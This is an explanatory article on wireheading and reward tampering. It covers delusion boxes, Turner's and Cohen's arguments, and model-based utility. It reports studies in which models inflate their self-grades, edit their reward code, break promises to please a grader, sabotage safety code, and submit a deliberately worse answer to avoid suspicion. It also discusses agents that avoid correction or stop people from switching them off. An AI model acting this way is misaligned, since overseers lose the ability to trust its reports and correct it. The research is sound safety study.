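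Fickinger and colleagues derive how strong the attraction is for an agent that maximises the entropy, or average unpredictability, of its observations. If the agent can divide its time freely, the share it spends in each place is proportional to e<sup>h</sup>, where h is the entropy of what it sees there. The agent would therefore spend 1,000 times as long in front of a television that shows 1,000 equally likely pictures as in a room that always looks the same.

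Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm or a limited model can make even a predictable world look random, with the same result. This weakens Statement 4 for real agents. A universal agent can work out what any program it sends to the box will do, but a real agent could send a program that displays the digits of a calculation too long for it to follow, and so keep receiving observations it couldn't predict.

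One early remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to 1991 work by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. A later method counted only errors about things the agent could affect, but it fails if the agent has a remote control for the television, because the agent can then change the channel. The problem remains a standard test. For example, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which also rewards improvement in prediction, uses a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells show a new random pattern at every visit.

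### Separating knowledge from noise

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) redefined the knowledge-seeker for worlds that contain chance. Its agent, KL-KSA, is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The agent's hypotheses can assign probabilities to observations, so it can represent a television's output as random. In Aslanides's formulation, the agent's utility is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

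Suppose a warning light in the office is either stuck on red or turns red or green at random each second, and the two are equally likely. The robot has a 75% chance of seeing red when it next looks, so a surprise-seeker expects 0.81 bits of surprise, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Noise accounts for 0.5 bits of this, and would remain even if the robot knew which kind of light it was. The other 0.31 bits is information about which kind it is. If the robot sees green, it knows that the light is random, and KL-KSA has nothing more to learn from it. A surprise-seeker now expects one bit of surprise from every look, so it has more reason to stay than before.

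Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, whereas a trap with constant observations would be ideal for the prediction-seeker.

Aslanides tested software versions of these agents in a small grid of tiles, with a source of random observations next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise, while KL-KSA explored normally. In another experiment, the grid contained a dispenser that gave a large reward 75% of the time. When the dispenser's location was the only thing KL-KSA didn't know, it found the dispenser and then wandered at random, since no action could give it more information. The two agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the dispenser because its random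 rewards were the only noise left. They collected more reward than an agent designed to maximise it, a result Aslanides could not explain.

### Would a knowledge-seeker suit general AI?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to general AI, because it is the only one that behaves as designed. But they judge this by the agent's own utility function, which doesn't include what people want. The robot that scrubs a mark to see whether it comes off has no reason to clean the rest of the floor once it knows. If it didn't know how coffee dries on carpet, it would have a reason to spill some. KL-KSA is also indifferent to the dispenser, so people couldn't use rewards to direct it.

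Thorough exploration can also be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything so that it misses nothing. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will eventually either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

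The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. A working delusion box would violate this assumption, but Cohen and colleagues say that the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without the assumption. The theorem concerns agents that seek reward, so it does not directly cover KL-KSA, but two of the agents it covers use KL-KSA's method to explore in bursts. KL-KSA also avoids traps, but this offers limited protection because an agent can avoid only the traps it has some reason to suspect.

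Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that it defers less and less often.

Designers could also add knowledge-seeking to an agent that has another goal. Aslanides describes BayesExp, which normally maximises reward but switches to knowledge-seeking whenever it expects to learn enough. This makes it more likely to find both good strategies and delusion boxes. Once it had found a delusion box, its reward-maximising part would have the same reason to use the box as the agent in Statement 1.

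## Would agents trained by today's methods want such a box?

The reward-maximiser in Ring and Orseau's theory wants reward because its equations define it that way. Nobody writes such equations into a modern language model. Engineers start with a neural network, let it act, score the results, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Reward shapes the resulting agent, but researchers disagree about whether the agent also wants reward, enough to cover its own camera to get it.

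### What a training step does with reward

One of the simplest training methods is an algorithm called REINFORCE. After each attempt, the training program changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the probability the policy gave to a, the action it took after history h. The gradient ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and α is the step size. The update makes an action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

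Suppose the cleaning robot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of scrubbing a stain, which starts at 0, so the robot scrubs half the stains it meets. It scrubs one and earns 1 against a baseline of 0.6. The gradient is 0.5, so with α = 1 the parameter rises by (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the robot now has about a 55% chance of scrubbing the next stain.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The update works even if the robot has no concept of reward, and in ordinary training of this kind a language model never receives the reward as input. An action also cannot be reinforced until the agent takes it. If the robot tapes over its lens in one shift out of a million, it will work for a million shifts, on average, before reward can strengthen the habit.

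### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this mechanism that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent that does a "reward optimizer", meaning that it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer. A cleaning robot that was one would choose 100 points and a dirty floor over no points and a clean floor.

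Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is then processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has made it care about that. If it wants rubbish in the bin, it also has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that reinforcing button-pressing would lead it to bin less rubbish. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

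Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not specifically favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for robots that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but most people want other things.

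Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, which would use a delusion box if one existed. But Turner points out that these theorems require the agent to explore very thoroughly, and that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A sensible agent won't try wireheading just to find out how much reward it would get.

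Reward-seeking is still possible. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this will be rewarding", the update strengthens that thought too, and Turner accepts that some people come to value reward strongly. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, since it maximises reward by construction, but doubts that AIXI resembles anything engineers will train.

A note added to the essay in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a world model to plan. This excludes the cleaning robot. Turner suspected that the main lessons would carry over to agents with world models, but the argument about what gets reinforced is much weaker for an agent whose planner explicitly searches for reward.

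### Why a capable learner might test the other hypothesis

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) expect sufficiently advanced agents to try to control their reward signal. Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

The argument assumes that the designers have a magic box displaying a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to work out what determines this reward. It could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, the proximal model. Both models fit every reward so far because nothing has come between the box and the camera.

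The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in this way, because it correctly describes the machinery. Cohen and colleagues describe the reward as a message. An agent may conclude that its designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

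Even an agent that thinks the proximal model is unlikely can have reason to test it, just as a reward-maximiser can have reason to try a delusion box that it thinks is only 1% likely to exist. The office robot could hold a picture of a clean floor in front of its lens. It would lose a little cleaning time once, but if the trick worked, it could raise its score in every later shift.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion:

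1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes valuing information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. The agent's actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it secure control of its reward.
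6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four lead the agent to run the test. The last two also lead it to stop people from interfering. People would switch off a robot they found with a picture over its lens, and an agent that plans for the long term would have to prevent that.

Some of these assumptions fail for familiar systems. The third fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one about a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because it has little to gain from an experiment.

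One interviewer asked whether the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and mark those rewards as false, for instance by pressing a button. Cohen replied that a slightly longer version of the proximal model would still fit, in which reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Enough complications of this sort might bias an agent toward the distal model, and Cohen would like researchers to find out.

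### Where the two arguments conflict

The interviewers also asked Cohen about Turner's essay. He replied that an agent can't handle new tasks unless it can learn what counts as success as it goes. If it has fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to discover what raises the score in each. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and that observation reaches it through physical equipment that it could interfere with. Cohen also asked whether an agent could really become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

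Turner's rubbish-collecting robot already cares about rubbish, so it treats the button as a fact about its surroundings rather than as evidence about its goal. Testing what really causes the reward would have no value for it. In Cohen's terms, this robot has such a strong bias toward the distal model that the third assumption fails. Cohen makes the same point about chess, where "it wants to win" and "it believes that reward comes from winning" are two descriptions of the same agent. So both sides could accept that a robot with fixed goals would leave the button alone. They disagree about whether training produces such robots, and neither argument includes a way to measure that.

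Cohen and Turner also have different systems in mind. Cohen discusses future agents that plan far ahead. In response to the comparison with evolution, Cohen argues that evolution could only test people in situations that actually occurred, so it could not prepare them for sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a world model can also train an agent on imagined situations, including ones in which reward and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together. Cohen expects better algorithms to weed out agents that pursue only those accompanying things. Turner's restricted claim does not cover such algorithms.

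Language models match neither picture exactly. They learn mostly by policy-gradient methods, as Turner assumes, but only after pretraining on a huge amount of text, some of which discusses reward and AI systems that pursue it. For this reason, Turner withdrew one of the original arguments in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. The argument was that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward, so training can't strengthen them. A pretrained model already has the concept of reward, and may have absorbed a stereotype of clever AIs that chase it. Turner now gives reward-seeking a higher probability than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

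### When tampering earns reward directly

An early demonstration, from 2017, used an agent that maximises reward by definition. In AIXIjs, Aslanides's software for simulating universal agents, one tile of a small grid lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries an enormous reward. The agent goes to the tile and stops pursuing the rewards its designers intended. This confirms that Ring and Orseau's reasoning holds in running code, but it does not address Turner's objection, because the agent's goal of maximising reward was built in rather than learned through training.

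Language models allow a more relevant test. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) first prove a simplified relative of Statement 1. If one action always manipulates the reward to its maximum of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1 per step, then starting with the manipulation is better than starting with honest work by at least 1 − r. Like Statement 1, this result describes the best policy but doesn't establish whether training will find it.

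They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They used REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the Control condition, an external score of the answer set the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score still set the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

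In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so the models overrated their summaries even when the grade didn't affect their reward. The difference of 0.37 is the effect of letting the grade set the reward. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

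Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. A simpler explanation is that a model has less room to inflate its grade when its answers are more accurate. If it always gives itself a 1, its inflation is 1 minus its accuracy, so inflation is highest on the task where it is least accurate.

This experiment shows that models learn to tamper when tampering earns reward. But the result would have been the same if Turner is right, because it doesn't require the model to want a high reward or to look for one elsewhere. The model could easily produce high grades, the update strengthened them each time they beat the running average, and after a few hundred rounds the model produced little else.

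### When nobody has rewarded the tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for tampering that training had not directly rewarded. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Learning the earlier kinds of gaming had therefore sometimes led the model to a new and worse kind. But Turner takes the rarity of the tampering as support for the original essay, since a model that wanted reward would be unlikely to pass up the chance so often.

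In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process that they knew allowed cheating, and gave it information about ways to cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in settings unrelated to passing tests, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research. The sabotage earned no reward, so a desire for reward doesn't explain it well.

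The same researchers found that they could prevent much of this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still earned reward for cheating, so the result supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent was thinking when it earned it. The remedy is only partial, however. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which undesirable behaviour still occurred.

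### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, devised a more direct test of motive. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. If changing only those beliefs changes the behaviour, the model was not just repeating a habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes seeking reward from rote patterns such as hard-coding the answers to faulty test cases.

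The researchers taught models the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, because capable models often recognise a prompt that states such preferences as a test. One copy of a model might learn that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference.

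Both preferences have to be there. In early trials with only one, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. With the grader G and another authority D on opposite sides, Højmark and colleagues calculate

Δ = logit R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − logit R(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader wants f, and the second is for the copy that believes the other authority does. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

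They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model favored the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so the late checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

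The researchers then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
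| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will run unit tests, makes the promise and breaks it. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model can falsify a report.

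These results are harder to reconcile with Turner's 2022 essay than the earlier ones are. Training had never rewarded the model for following the preferences in those invented documents, yet the model applied them to new tasks, as an agent with a goal would. Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, although the documents never mentioned test files. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

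The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

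Other evidence suggests that models now reason about where their scores come from, as Cohen's first assumption requires. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

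Models do occasionally interfere with the measurement. A reader of Turner's later essay recalled a model that, when told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer to return zero. This is very close to putting tape over a camera lens, but we can't tell from it why the model did this. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If it had cared only about that score, it would have submitted the perfect solution.

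Turner would count his prediction as failed if a model with only standard training chose a higher reward signal over completing the task when it couldn't have both. It would have to do this more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and also try to influence the signal itself. The o3 checkpoints don't meet this standard, because these tests didn't make them choose between reward and the task. In the promise test they pleased the grader by completing the task, and in the style tests they could write working code with either kind of quotation mark.

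## Can utility be computed from the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs?

The cleaning robot gains from a fake photograph only if its score depends on photographs. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed basing an agent's utility instead on what its world model implies about the world. If the robot tapes over its lens, its model attributes the black pictures to the tape, so they shouldn't change its estimate of how clean the floor is.

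Hibbard got the idea from introspection. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives the example of a dog owner who cares how the dogs in the kitchen are doing but can't see or hear them, and so relies on a mental model in which they are resting and reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what the owner sees, but it updates only the owner's model of make-believe worlds.

### From history to model to utility

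The agent begins by finding the program that best explains its history:

λ(h) = argmax<sub>q</sub> P(h | q) ρ(q).

Here q is a candidate program, which may include random events, and ρ(q) is its prior weight, set by its length as in AIXI. P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. This agent keeps only the best program, whereas AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of all the programs that fit.

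It then computes utility from the internal states of that program:

u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) · u<sub>q</sub>(h, z).

Each z is one way the hidden states could have gone, such as a stain coming off or staying. Suppose the robot scrubs the stain and then covers its lens. If its model gives scrubbing an 80% chance of success, its utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the robot used a delusion box to show itself a spotless floor.

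This utility function still takes a history as its input, so it fits into Ring and Orseau's value equations and doesn't contradict their results. Their reward-maximiser and goal-seeker score only the observations in that history, whereas Hibbard's agent also needs the record of its actions to explain why the observations changed.

### An agent that leaves the box alone

One of Hibbard's two worked examples works like a guessing game about a lamp. Every fourth step, a switch randomly sets the lamp to on or off, and the lamp stays that way in between. At each step the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on at the next step, and it gets a utility of 1 if it is right. The agent sees the lamp through a camera, but it can overwrite the picture with either "on" or "off".

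During an initial training period, the agent only learns how its surroundings work. It discovers that if it overwrites the picture for a step or two and then stops, the earlier picture returns. Something other than the picture must have stored the lamp's state in the meantime, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the lamp. The agent then switches to its permanent utility function, which scores the agent's guesses against that variable.

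If the agent leaves the box alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites the picture, it can't follow the lamp and is right only half the time. If the designers had instead scored its guesses against the picture, the agent could have done better by making the picture match every guess.

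| What the guess has to match | Average utility without the box | Average utility with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp, as the agent's model represents it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The argument rules out constant use of the box but not all use. The agent needs to see the lamp only once every four steps, just after the switch, and could watch fake pictures the rest of the time without doing any worse. Hibbard similarly concedes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. This is fairly harmless, since such an agent still guesses as well as it would by looking.

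Hibbard's general explanation is that these agents have to sharpen their probabilities to get more utility. This holds for a guessing game, but not quite for the cleaning robot, whose utility is the probability that the floor is clean. If that probability is 80%, a perfectly reliable photograph has an 80% chance of raising it to 100% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0, so the average stays at 80%. Looking helps the robot only because it can then return to the stains that remain without wasting time on those that are gone. The robot still has a reason to avoid the delusion box, because the box would take away this guidance and give it nothing in return.

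Hibbard proves that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its utility function so that fake pictures satisfy it, provided that the environment can't alter its program and that it changes itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, and a successor that cared about pictures would do worse at guessing the lamp. In a 2013 note, Hibbard gives a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict.

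Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not show that model-based agents in general avoid the box. The proof about self-modification is more general, but it applies to agents with any utility function, including agents that use the box.

### Observation-utility agents

In the same year that Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that reward-maximisers would pursue goals that conflict with those of the people who built them. Dewey contrasted them with observation-utility agents, which apply their own utility function to their whole history of interaction with the world.

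*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes between simulating evaluations and evaluating simulations. A reward-maximiser simulates evaluations by predicting the numbers its scoring program will produce. An agent that evaluates simulations predicts what will happen, then scores that prediction with the function it has now. Suppose the cleaning robot could edit its scoring program to give higher scores. A reward-maximiser would rate this plan highly. An agent that evaluates simulations would see no point in it, because it scores the plan with its current program rather than the edited one.

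This alone does not keep the robot away from the tape. If its utility function depends only on photographs, a plan that ends in fake photographs of clean rooms still scores well. The designers could use the record of actions to give no utility to any history in which the robot covers its lens, but they would also have to anticipate every other way of spoiling the picture. Dewey shows that any agent can be written as an observation-utility agent, including Hibbard's agents and the goal-seeker that uses the box. Whether such an agent uses the box depends on what its utility function computes from the history.

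Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start. It weighs candidate utility functions by the evidence in its history, which works only if it can trust that evidence.

### Causal diagrams of tampering

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which kinds of tampering could benefit an agent. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the robot, one chain of solid arrows runs from scrubbing to the floor, then to the photograph, and then to the reward.

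An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The diagram can therefore rule out a motive but can't prove one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. A designer wants to keep the chain that runs through the floor and remove any chain that reaches the scoring equipment another way.

#### Tampering with the reward function

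In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds but mistakenly start the agent with a reward function that rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. On two other squares, the agent can itself reverse the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

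The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite its own code. Let Θ<sub>t</sub> be the agent's reward function at step t and S<sub>t</sub> the state of the world. A standard agent planning at step k maximises the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) over future steps. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>), so it judges every future state by its current reward function and gains no reward directly by changing later ones.

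A new reward function would still indirectly affect the states the agent cares about now, because it would change the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its reward function, even if it contains mistakes. In the grid, it avoids the user, who would correct the reward function, and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

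Neither version is best for every purpose. The agent that avoids the user would also guard its reward function against accidents, while the one that accepts the user's correction has no motive to do so. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, an agent might change its own to convince them that it would cooperate.

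#### Tampering with the input

In a second grid, the agent sees only four squares and gets a reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to little pictures taped to a camera lens. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the agent falsifies the reward function's input without changing the function itself.

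Input tampering is harder to prevent. The robot can run its scoring program on any imagined photograph, but it has no comparable program that takes the real state of the floor and returns the photograph an untampered camera would take. The robot needs the camera to find dirt, which gives it one reason to leave the lens clear. But if the scoring program had a separate camera, the robot could cover that one and still see where it was going.

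Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a reward function that depends on the whole history, which could reward the agent only for following one approved course of action. In the grid, this would be to move one step up, move one step to the right, and then stop. But a designer who knew the right course of action could program it into the agent directly.

Their more practical remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, a summary of what the agent has inferred from its history, and the observations serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. This works in the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth fake picture, which removes them all. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict later observations.

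The two main remedies can be combined, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, neither kind of tampering would help the resulting agent get reward. This goes further than Hibbard's two examples, but it depends on a reward function that can correctly read the agent's beliefs, which in a trained agent may be the internal state of a neural network. Designers also have to choose the right goal, because a robot rewarded for believing that one corner is clean can still stay there all day.

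### The model has to contain the thing that matters

If an agent computes utility from its model, the model has to represent whatever the designers care about. Suppose there is dirt under a heavy filing cabinet that the robot never moves. A model with the dirt and a model without it predict the same photographs. The agent has no evidence to distinguish them, so it will prefer the simpler model, which is probably the one without the dirt.

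Everitt and colleagues recognise this limit. Representing progress on a task helps a model predict observations only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. They point out that a reward function could give reward only when the task is clearly complete, which would encourage the robot to move the cabinet and look. That helps with dirt the robot could uncover, but not with things it has no way of observing.

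### Finding it inside the model

Even if the model represents the floor, somebody has to identify which part of the model does so. Designers can't do this in advance because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard suggests that they write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the agent to match against its model later. A utility function might then be 1 when a particular named person is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps looking.

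In Hibbard's other worked example, the environment has three on–off variables, and the agent can observe only two. Its observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two on–off variables have only four combinations, so the agent infers that there is a third. The utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which identifies the third variable only because the model has no other unobserved variables.

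A more worrying mistake is to match the specification to the wrong variable. Suppose the designers use thousands of photographs labelled "clean" or "dirty" to specify that the floor should be clean. The robot's model has one variable for the floor and another for what the camera shows, and the two agree in all those photographs. If the specification is matched to the camera variable, the robot will still use the delusion box, even though it has a model-based utility function and an accurate model. If it experiments with the box, as the lamp agent did, it will learn that the picture and the floor are different things, but not which of them the designers meant.

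*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how those things really are, even when they will never find out. People represent these things as variables in their models of the world, and the pointers problem is to determine what those variables correspond to in the real world or in another agent's model.

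Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, usually in news reports, but misses killings that nobody reported. The AI may learn that people want such killings kept out of the news. This is like scoring the robot by its photographs, except that a person now sees the misleading pictures. If people ranked the AI's possible actions instead, they would have to predict the results, and some actions may not fit into their understanding of the world. Wentworth's example is premodern people trying to judge genetic engineering.

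Wentworth sees a dilemma in choosing which model the AI should use. If it uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, but the AI's model may contain no ghosts whose happiness it could increase.

Most things people care about are less elusive than ghosts. Wentworth notes that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that studying one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could therefore recognise the pattern. A language model that has read millions of descriptions of clean floors probably has a usable concept of one. This makes it more likely that the agent's model contains the right variable, but engineers still have to connect the agent's utility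 to it, because a robot can understand exactly what its designers mean by a clean floor and still get its utility from the picture.

### When a better model replaces the old one

An agent that keeps learning may eventually replace the model its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the agent's account of what the world consists of. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

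De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and keeping the old utility function. The translation φ assigns each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. A computer search chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

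In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as most people would expect.

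The end of the corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose its goal had been the third of the four places, which looks the same as the second. The same translation would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the third. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from either model whether it is what the designers wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

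Replacing a model can cause problems even when the old and new models describe the same things. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as confidence in state 1 would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model or to change its reward function to match the new one. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no such reason, so someone else has to make sure the reward function still interprets its beliefs correctly.

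De Blanc points out that a utility function based on observations avoids ontological crises, because the agent's possible inputs stay the same whatever it learns about physics. AIXI's reward, for example, is still the same part of its input after it discovers quantum mechanics. De Blanc rejects this solution, however, because it leaves the agent with a signal it may manipulate. Designers who want to avoid the delusion box therefore have to define utility over something other than inputs, which may need translating when the agent's model of the world changes.

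### Would a bad model fail in simpler ways first?

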